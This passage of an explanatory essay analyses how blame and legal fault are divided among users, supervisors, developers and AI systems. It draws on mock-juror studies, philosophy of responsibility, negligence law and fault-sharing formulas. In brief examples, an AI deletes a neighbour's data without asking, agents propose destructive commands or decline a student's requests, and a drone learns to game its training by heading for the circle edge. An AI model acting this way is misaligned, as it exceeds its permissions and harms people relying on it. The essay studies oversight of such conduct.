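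The fourth case is much like the engineer's. A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website but didn't mention that the server also held a neighbour's business data. To free up space, the AI deleted that data without asking. The neighbour had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In the second, they learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and could revise the percentages while a calculator showed the effect.

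Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in 37% of answers about the deleted-data case and in fewer than 10% of answers about the diet case. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deletion on the AI because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

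Three participants happened to give the same answer about the leaked novel at first, but then dealt with the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three, with the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

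Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the company. B gave the company 8 points less than A did, and gave 6 of those points to the user and 2 to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", but B may simply have rescaled the original shares to total 100%. Without the AI, those shares add up to 85%, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the user, which round to B's answer. Rescaling can't explain C's answer, which cut the company's share by 10 points and raised the victim's by 15. Under pure comparative fault, C's answer would have reduced the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

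A thought the company should absorb all of the AI's blame. By that standard, the user, the victim or both took on extra blame in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If participants should instead rescale the remaining shares, this happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding two that had put all the fault on the AI and so left nothing to rescale. The user took on extra blame in 48 of the 71 answers and in 16 of the 26.

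The 27% figure is better evidence of a moral crumple zone. The 73% figure includes people who departed from the standard only by not holding the company responsible for everything its AI did. Holding the company responsible might be a good rule, and employers are already responsible for their employees in a similar way, but nobody had told the participants to apply it. The 26 answers are also only about 7% of all the answers that passed the attention checks, since most answers had not blamed the AI at all. Some of the 26 may reflect second thoughts, because the experiment had no comparison group that revised its answers without learning about the AI's legal status.

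### Did the mock jurors avoid the thresholds?

The last phase tested whether people adjust their percentages when a small change would decide who gets paid, and they rarely did. Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant line, compared with 3 of 131 answers that crossed the same lines among those who learned only about rules without thresholds. When the researchers combined all the threshold rules, they estimated that learning about one made a result on the victim's side of the line about 4 percentage points more likely, but none of the four rules had a significant effect by itself.

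A few participants seem to have crossed a threshold deliberately. One lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, which would have raised the victim's compensation from nothing to $51,000, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make the company liable for the user's share as well, and justified this by assuming a promise about data safety that the story didn't mention. Participants who explained such changes gave reasons based on the facts of the case and didn't acknowledge the threshold.

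The experiment may understate how often this happens, because many participants' initial answers weren't near a threshold. In the two cases that tested the 50% bar, only about 40% of answers initially put the victim's share between 50% and 70%. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's analysis of real verdicts, which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states with no bar. That comparison can't prove that the bar caused the difference, but the jurors were deciding about real money.

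### Does the evidence support Elish?

There is fairly good evidence that people blame a machine less when a human was supposed to be watching it, but it is less clear that they blame the human more. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a supervisor equally whether the supervisor's partner was a machine or a human. By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that participants held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person.

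The distinction matters less for dividing a loss than for moral blame. Fault shares must add up to 100%, so leniency towards the machine's maker raises the supervisor's share even if nobody is angrier with the supervisor.

Elish doesn't expect a moral crumple zone in every accident, and *Moral Crumple Zones* gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. A software error in this radiation therapy machine caused massive overdoses in several patients in the 1980s. The display wrongly showed that the dose hadn't been delivered, so technicians sometimes gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the fault. The case fits the experiments reasonably well, because participants judged a driver whose job was to watch the road more harshly than a user whose AI decided to rob a bank.

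The Therac-25 accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had put the fault on the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. Within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said that "the Uber would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The official report on the software failures and disabled brakes came two months later. Someone who reads a paragraph about a crash in an experiment knows about as much as someone reading the first news reports, and far less than a juror.

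### From short stories to jury trials

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to let manufacturers off when both the human and the machine had erred. Iyad Rahwan said in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, that the public "and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve technology". The *Benavides* verdict only partly fits this prediction, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

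Jurors may also be stricter with companies than the car experiments suggest. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. They also cite Lima and colleagues, who found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Blame ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to how much a juror would make each party pay.

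Legal instructions could make jurors think harder about what each party was able to do. The mock jurors had to say whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. When two parties both contributed unintentionally, the one to which more of these conditions applied received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when the same conditions applied to both, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. A lawyer might be able to predict which party a juror will blame more, but would find the percentages much harder to predict.

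The participants in these studies answered online surveys and, unlike jurors, could not discuss their answers. Deliberation might moderate extreme answers or reinforce the majority's first impression. The samples also differ from real juries. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and the median age in the study by Beckers and colleagues was 25.

Expert testimony could make the biggest difference. Beckers and colleagues didn't tell their participants how poorly people supervise automation, and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partly automated car. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions and distraction, held the driver less responsible. They may have been more sympathetic from the start, so this doesn't prove that an expert could persuade the others. Researchers could test that by giving only some mock juries evidence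 on how long drivers need to take back control before they deliberate.

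## Is it fair to blame a supervisor for a lapse most people would make?

It is often fair to blame a supervisor who chose to do something other than watch. It is much less fair to blame one whose attention drifted after an hour in which nothing happened, or who had no time to act. The argument against blame has two premises and a conclusion:

- A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
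- Watching a reliable machine for a long time without lapsing is beyond most people.
- So a supervisor who lapses while watching a reliable machine does not deserve blame for the harm.

The conclusion is about moral blame, so a court may still assign a share of the fault to a supervisor who isn't morally to blame. But a juror who finds the argument convincing will probably assign a smaller share.

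### What counts as a fair opportunity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the law should punish people only if they had normal capacities for obeying it and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, apply this idea to blame in general. They hold that people are blameworthy only if they can recognise what they ought to do and act on it, and their situation gives them a fair chance to do so. Duress can remove that chance, as when someone drives a getaway car because a robber has threatened their family. Brink and Nelkin also discuss Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will naturally feel a special kind of regret, but he has done nothing to feel guilty about. A supervisor who was watching the road and had half a second to act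 is in much the same position.

It is hard to say when a person is unable to do something. Stephen Morse, a criminal-law theorist, doubts that addicts' cravings are irresistible, because an addict would resist them at gunpoint. The same argument works less well for a driver who has to watch the road for an hour, because drivers' attention sometimes drifts even when their lives depend on it. Brink and Nelkin answer Morse with the example of a woman so afraid of public places that she would leave home only to escape imminent death. She can go out in some sense, but not one that makes it fair to blame her for staying in. They also allow for partial excuses, so a task can be hard enough to reduce blame without being impossible.

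Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's fair opportunity theory can't account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. This could matter for supervisors, because people who are daydreaming usually don't realise it. Some philosophers hold that nobody is culpable for an unwitting wrong unless it traces back to a knowing one. Rudy-Hiller disagrees and defends blame for negligence that was unwitting from start to finish, based on what the person was capable of. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, replies that capacity alone doesn't explain why a negligent act reflects badly on anyone, and would add a requirement about quality of will, roughly whether the person cared enough about others.

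Greenberg's addition seems right for supervisors. A driver who ignores the road because a message seems more important shows less concern for pedestrians than one who tries to watch but fails. So a fair opportunity is probably necessary for blame but may not be sufficient.

### Is constant watching beyond people?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that a supervisor must have enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control to be morally responsible. They think a supervisor can lack self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, as it might when overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

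Observers in vigilance experiments got worse over time, but on average they still detected at least half of the signals. So people can keep watch, but they seem unable to do it without ever lapsing.

Suppose a conscientious engineer has an independent 1% chance of failing to read each approval prompt properly. The chance of at least one lapse in 100 prompts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The engineer could easily have read any particular prompt, but would have been lucky to read them all. If the one they skip is dangerous, it would be odd to blame them much more than a colleague who skipped a harmless one. An engineer who reads only one prompt in ten has no such excuse. A supervisor's conduct over a whole session is therefore better evidence of how much blame they deserve than the single prompt they missed.

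Sterz and colleagues also define an effective supervisor as one who is morally responsible and wants to do the job properly. If they are right, a company can't design a job in which lapses are excusable and still count the person doing it as an effective safeguard. They caution that their account of responsibility is not a blueprint for the law.

### The supervisor accepted the job

George McGee knew that noticing stop signs was his job, and Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road. Other people rely on such commitments. If a swimmer drowns because a bored lifeguard stopped watching, most people would blame the lifeguard, however natural the boredom was. Pilots and anaesthetists also spend long periods watching for rare emergencies, and few passengers or patients would accept inattention as an excuse.

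Lifeguards, pilots and anaesthetists are good examples of how a dull job can carry a duty to pay attention, but they don't depend on willpower alone. Lifeguards commonly rotate between posts and take breaks, airliners normally have two pilots, and anaesthetists have monitors that sound alarms. All of them train for emergencies. A company that wants its supervisors to meet a lifeguard's standard should give them comparable support, but Uber had cut its crews to one operator. A private motorist gets even less support, and probably didn't think of buying a car as taking on a job that requires constant attention.

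### Fault before the lapse

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it is about to happen, but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Philosophers call tying responsibility to an earlier choice in this way "tracing". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies it to people who work with automated systems. Tracing explains why a driver who picked up a phone can't defend himself by saying he could no longer see the road. The same goes for someone who starts a shift exhausted when they could have stayed home.

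Tracing also applies to people who never check whether they can do the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should find out before take-off whether the system will allow the manoeuvres the pilot might need. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if it was unavoidable once the plane was in the air. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility may instead trace back to one of them. The designers must also make it reasonably easy for the pilot to check.

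Blame can be traced back to an earlier choice only if that choice was wrong. Suppose a driver switches on Level 2 automation on a motorway, as the manual allows, and begins to daydream after 40 minutes. The only earlier choice was to use the product as intended. If that was blameworthy, so is every other customer's decision to use it, and the company that encouraged them all is at least as much to blame. The driver is more to blame if they noticed their attention slipping and carried on. After so many strikeouts for inattention, both McGee and Tesla almost certainly knew of the problem.

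### Reasonable conduct and average conduct

A court doesn't have to excuse a lapse just because most people would have made it. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and speeding doesn't become reasonable because most drivers on a road do it. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) describes two ways to judge a driver who fails to take over from a Level 3 car. A court could treat unusual attentiveness as a skill that anyone using such a car must have, or it could decide that a reasonable person doesn't have to do something psychologists have found the average person can't do. Selbst thinks either approach is defensible, but expects the stricter one to discourage use of the technology and the more lenient one to leave more victims uncompensated.

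Strictness has some precedent in American courts, which traditionally required railways and other common carriers to give passengers the "highest degree of care practicable under the circumstances". Selbst regards this rule as an outlier, and notes that Arizona's Supreme Court held in 2012 that carriers owe only reasonable care in all the circumstances.

Ordinary negligence law can also be strict about lapses. The legal scholar Mark Grady says it requires "perfect compliance", since the imaginary reasonable person never forgets a precaution. Real people do forget, so they can be liable for lapses that even the most conscientious person could not avoid entirely. Selbst thinks we accept this because such cases are exceptional. But with a Level 3 car, lapses during take-overs could become the main cause of crashes. Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions.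 It can produce so many unnecessary warnings that they ignore it or switch it off, and it records that they did.

The stricter approach is easier to defend as a rule about who pays than as a judgement about who deserves blame. An injured pedestrian should be compensated even if watching a car drive itself is hard, and the motorist chose to use the car and probably has insurance. But the same approach should apply to the company, because it can predict that many drivers will lapse, even if it can't predict which ones or when, and it can change the design.

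### Errors that a user cannot recognise

Selbst is mainly concerned with AI that advises people, such as a tool that recommends a diagnosis. These tools are valuable largely because they find patterns that people can't see, so a doctor often can't tell a mistaken recommendation from one that is surprising but correct. The doctor can foresee that the tool will sometimes be wrong, but not when. Selbst argues that courts would then have to hold users liable for either all of the tool's errors or almost none, and would probably choose almost none.

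Suppose a doctor misses a condition that a reasonable doctor would have diagnosed. The patient has a straightforward malpractice claim. If the doctor instead relies on a tool that is more accurate overall, and the tool misses the condition, the patient may have no claim against the doctor. Fewer patients would be harmed, but those who were would be less likely to be compensated.

Selbst makes an exception for obvious errors. In one experiment, researchers trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to head for the edge. If the drone had been giving instructions to a human pilot, the pilot would have seen that they made no sense and ignored them.

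Driving is closer to the drone example than to the diagnosis. Selbst treats the AI in self-driving cars as a special case that humans can oversee reliably, because a driver doesn't need to understand the software to see a lorry. A driver's main difficulty is paying attention and reacting in time. Coding agents fall in between. An engineer who knows what a folder contains can recognise a command to delete it as a mistake, but may never notice a subtle defect in a thousand lines of working code.

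Victims who can't recover damages from the user might still recover them from the developer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because an AI agent caused harm in a new or obscure way. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should gradually expand the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries caused by AI models. Selbst worries that relying on claims against manufacturers would let professionals avoid their own duties by "buying a fancier computer". That would be a problem if only one party could be liable, but a court can hold both liable, the developer for a bad tool and the doctor for ignoring an obvious error.

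Matthias had already argued more generally, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can be responsible for what it does, because neither can predict it. People traditionally hold one or the other responsible for what a machine does, so society would have to either stop using learning machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

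The conclusion is too strong. Even if a company can't predict exactly how its machine will go wrong, it can usually predict that the machine sometimes will, and it chooses to release it anyway. Victims can also be compensated even when no one is to blame. Employers already pay for their employees' negligence without having done anything wrong.

### Control without constant watching

Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea of "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. They wanted people to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for such control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what the weapon does, but has too little information to control it meaningfully.

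They propose two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter for them. They give the example of image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

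The tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. *Benavides* is similar in some ways. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, while Tesla knew more about the car's limits and insisted that driving was McGee's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend studying whether drivers are able and motivated to do what a system requires of them, and providing new training and licences if they aren't.

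Baum and colleagues would place more of the supervisor's responsibility before the agent acts, in what they call "anticipatory oversight". They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save her little time if she approved every reply, but if she reviewed only its overall results, she might learn too late that it had been declining a student's requests for supervision. So she specifies in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must consult her. Later she inspects what it did and revises her instructions.

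This weakens the argument from fair opportunity. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people don't have to answer for a harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against it. But Baum and colleagues defend a strict moral answerability that requires only an earlier chance to take precautions. The head of the group therefore owes the student an explanation, though she may not deserve blame if her instructions were sensible and she could not have anticipated the problem. She probably does deserve blame if she wrote careless instructions or never inspected the results. If her instructions were good but the software didn't follow them, the developer has to answer for that.

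It is fairer to expect good preparation than unbroken attention, because most people can prepare well. But it may not prevent more harm. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved actions one at a time. Baum and colleagues warn that written instructions and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", and argue that organisations should not yet deploy high-risk agents that nobody can oversee properly. Their account is about one person supervising agents under rules she sets herself, so it only partly fits the engineer in the invented case, whose employer decided what the agent could access.

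The account doesn't provide a way to divide fault either. Baum and colleagues hold that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so a supervisor and a developer can each be fully answerable for the same harm, whereas jurors have to divide fault between them.

### Does requiring a human protect anyone?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts the policies' assumptions about what human overseers can do. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations could make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training did not eliminate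 over-reliance. Green also cites a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given him the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision, and that a judge's discretion doesn't make an inaccurate score more accurate.

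Such policies can also shift accountability to the person using the tool, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

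Most of this evidence concerns predictions and matches that an official can't verify quickly, so it doesn't show that drivers are equally bad at noticing lorries. The argument about accountability applies more widely, because a software firm that gives an agent too much access can blame the engineer who clicked "approve", just as the police chief blamed the officers.

Removing the human could make things worse, and Green doesn't recommend it. Drivers sometimes brake for vehicles their cars failed to detect. Approval prompts seem to add less protection, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped very few of the dangerous commands the automated check had missed.

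A supervisor can be worth having without deserving blame for every failure. If a person catches half of a machine's dangerous errors and nobody else could catch more, it makes sense to employ that person but not to blame them for the other half. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that the planned human oversight works, then submit the case to public review. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

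### Why the supervisor did not act

Supervisors who choose to be distracted have the weakest excuse. Someone who watches a television show on a phone while supervising a car, or turns off approval prompts against company policy, gives up a chance to catch mistakes. The difficulty of staying alert doesn't excuse a supervisor who wasn't trying to. The company may still share the blame if it knew about the habit and did nothing.

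A supervisor whose mind drifts because the work is monotonous deserves much less blame, and sometimes none. How much depends on whether they noticed the problem, whether they could have taken a break, and how well they had been watching until then. Whoever set the shift length and crew size had more time to think about the risk. A court might still find the supervisor negligent, because the legal standard makes little allowance for momentary lapses.

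A supervisor who had no time to act is not to blame for failing to intervene. Sterz and colleagues note that a person may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, or even press a button in a split second. A driver who was reading a message may still deserve criticism for risking other people's lives, but not for failing to do something impossible.

Other supervisors have time but lack the information or authority to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a supervisor's ability to intervene, which includes permission, skill and an accurate understanding of the situation, from whether a workable intervention is available. An employee who may stop a machine but expects trouble for every delay has a real but unattractive option, while one whose stop button doesn't work has no option. In *Don't blame me*, people without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less than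 people who had one, and that they had less to do with the drone's crash. The paper recommends telling supervisors clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that they don't become scapegoats.

The engineer in the invented case had the authority to refuse the command and as much time as they needed. Whether they had enough information depends on whether they knew the folder held the client's live records.

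## Can each party's share be calculated?

Several formulas can calculate shares of fault from a description of an accident, but someone first has to decide how the supervisor should have behaved. That decision often affects the result more than the choice of formula does. The formulas are probably more useful for showing the assumptions behind a percentage than for replacing the jury.

### Counting what would have to change

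Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the "but for" test that negligence law uses for causation. This test has trouble with redundant causes. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have to change before the act made a difference. If the smallest such number is *k*, then

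degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. An act that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

In the invented case, the client would still have its records if any one of the engineer, the firm, the developer or the client had been careful, so each has a degree of 1. Scaling the four degrees to add up to 100% gives each party 25%, however careless it was.

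Now suppose two engineers both reviewed and approved the command. If either could have blocked it alone, each still has a degree of 1. If the command would have run unless both refused, each has a degree of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

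The engineer's degree of blame depends on whether the calculation uses what the engineer knew or what they should have known. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the engineer approves this one without reading it, the degree of blame is 1/1,000. If the engineer should have read the command and recognised the client's folder, the degree of blame is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but high based on what the doctor would have learned from the medical literature and a blood-pressure test. Negligence usually depends on what a person should have known, so the higher figure is closer to the legal question, but the formula can't determine how carefully a reasonable engineer reads prompts.

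### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 100%, which makes them awkward for dividing a loss. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, always divides the whole loss. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that combined the Shapley value with causal models to distribute blame.

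To calculate it, imagine that everyone behaves properly at first, and then the parties' failures occur one at a time. Each failure may increase the expected loss. A party's share is the average increase due to its own failure, taken over every possible order. With *n* parties,

share of party *i* = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is any group that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the expected loss if only the members of *S* fail.

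Napel and Welter (2022) argue in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* that the Shapley value is the best way for cartel members to split the compensation they owe. They rely on mathematical properties that match common ideas of fairness, such as that a party that made no difference pays nothing and parties that contributed equally pay equally.

The client loses its records only if all four parties fail, so only the last failure in each order increases the loss. Each party is last in a quarter of the orders and again gets 25%. The imaginary jury's shares were 35%, 30%, 25% and 10%. A weighted version of the Shapley value can account for different degrees of fault. Using those percentages as the weights reproduces the jury's split, so in this case the calculation would add nothing to the jury's judgment.

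Weighted values are more useful when one party caused only part of the harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that they match the Restatement's two-step method, which divides the damage by causation where possible and then divides the rest by responsibility. Suppose a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and a careless surgeon makes the injury worse. The driver alone is responsible for the original break, and the driver and surgeon share responsibility for the extra harm.

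An earlier paper by the same economists, *How to share joint liability* (2013), calls a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it. It shows that weighted Shapley values always produce acceptable judgments, and that every acceptable judgment reveals a set of weights. The method is therefore good for describing verdicts, but a court can't use it to determine which weights are right.

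### A reviewer who checked nothing

The following illustration is invented. An AI agent proposes a dangerous command, and the reviewer approves it without looking. A reasonable reviewer would have caught a fraction *r* of such errors, and a properly designed agent would not have made this one. If the loss is 1, the expected losses are:

| Who fails | Expected loss |
|---|---:|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the reviewer | 0 |
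| Only the agent | 1 − *r* |
| Both | 1 |

The two failures can come in either order. If the reviewer fails first, that failure adds nothing to the expected loss, because there is no error to catch. If the reviewer fails second, the expected loss rises from 1 − *r* to 1, an increase of *r*. The reviewer's share is the average of 0 and *r*, or *r*/2. The agent's failure adds 1 − *r* if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so the developer and deployer together bear the average, 1 − *r*/2.

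Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With *r* = 0.136, the reviewer bears 6.8% of the loss and the agent's side bears 93.2%. With *r* = 0.9, the shares are 45% and 55%. The reviewer's share of a $1,000,000 loss is therefore $68,000 or $450,000 for the same conduct, depending on the value of *r*.

The difference is whether "reasonable" means average or proper performance. Selbst describes much the same choice for drivers of Level 3 cars. If it meant average performance and all reviewers stopped reading prompts, *r* would fall to zero, and so would the share of a reviewer who had never tried. Using proper performance prevents this, but a figure of 0.9 may be more than anyone can achieve over a full day. That figure would also let a developer that wrote confusing prompts pass almost half of the loss to the reviewer.

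A better baseline would be the proportion that trained engineers catch when they are trying, given the same prompts and workload. That proportion is probably higher than 13.6%, since some of the testers may not have been trying hard, but nobody has measured it.

Civil courts often avoid such fractions by asking what would more likely than not have happened. If a reasonable reviewer catches only 13.6% of these errors, this one would probably have got through anyway, so the reviewer's carelessness did not cause the loss and their share is zero rather than 6.8%. If *r* is 0.9, the carelessness probably did cause the loss, and the jury can set the share by the degree of fault.

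The formula can also cover a reviewer who made some effort. Suppose this reviewer normally catches a fraction *a* of dangerous errors, and a reasonable reviewer would catch all of those and some others. After a miss, the reviewer's share is

(*r* − *a*) ÷ [2 × (1 − *a*)].

With *r* = 0.9, a reviewer who catches half of the errors bears 40% of the loss from each one that gets through, compared with 45% for a reviewer who checks nothing. Catching half of the errors therefore benefits the reviewer mainly by halving the number of losses. A reviewer who meets the standard (*a* = *r*) bears none of the loss.

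The reviewer's share also depends on how many parties are counted. If the developer and deployer count as two parties instead of one, and the harm required both of them to fail, the reviewer's share falls from *r*/2 to *r*/3. With *r* = 0.9, it falls from 45% to 30%, even though nobody acted differently. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments similarly blamed a user less when the story mentioned more parties.

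### How much the human added

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer measure something different, which is how much the human's decisions affect what happens when the human works with an automated system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. Their measure is

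human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the action taken, *Y* is the system's output, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the output. If the output completely determines the action, the human's share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the action, the human's share is 1.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds for half of all items, and an inspector follows it 90% of the time, both when it sounds and when it doesn't. The inspector's action has an entropy of 1 bit if you don't know what the alarm did and about 0.47 bits if you do, so the inspector's share is 47%. This is surprisingly high for someone who usually obeys the alarm. The share would still be 47% if every departure from the alarm were a mistake.

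Douer and Meyer's measure gives a share of 0 to a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends, because the reviewer adds nothing. The Shapley calculation gives the same reviewer a positive share because they should have contributed. Douer and Meyer's measure is a reasonable description of human influence, but a court that used it to divide damages would reward people for not checking.

The measure helps test whether a human supervisor has any real influence. Douer and Meyer model an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a human who combines its advice with their own observations in the best possible way. When the weapon is more than twice as good as the human at telling the two apart, the human's share is below 20%. When it is over three times as good, the share is close to zero. If the human and the weapon are equally good, the human's share is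 about 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor.

It makes no difference in this model whether the human must approve each attack or can only veto it. However, the model does not include time, and lack of time can be the main obstacle to a veto for a real supervisor.

### Calculated and perceived responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students acted as factory inspectors and decided from a rectangle's height whether an item was defective, while a system advised them with a red or green light. The task was easier for half of them. Each student used a more accurate system and a less accurate one for 100 items each, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

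The calculated shares in the table assume that students made the best possible use of the advice, while the measured shares are based on what students actually did. Perceived responsibility is the average of three ratings of how much students had relied on themselves rather than the system. The accuracy figures for students are the best they could do without help if they gave both kinds of error equal weight.

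| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share | Perceived responsibility (1–7) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's predictions were fairly close except when less accurate students used the better system. The model predicted a 12% share for those students, but they took 46% because they trusted their own judgment too much. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so a larger human share can mean worse supervision.

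In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to avoid missing defects, so it flagged almost all of them but also 65% of the intact items. The calculated human share was 73% with this system and 12% with the other, and the measured shares were 85% and 43%. An over-cautious warning system thus leaves much more of the decision to its user, and the same may be true of agents that request approval for nearly everything.

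In both experiments, perceived responsibility closely followed the measured share. The students seem to have had a good sense of how much they contributed, though the questions were about reliance rather than blame, and nobody was harmed. The system's perceived quality influenced their answers more than their measured contribution did.

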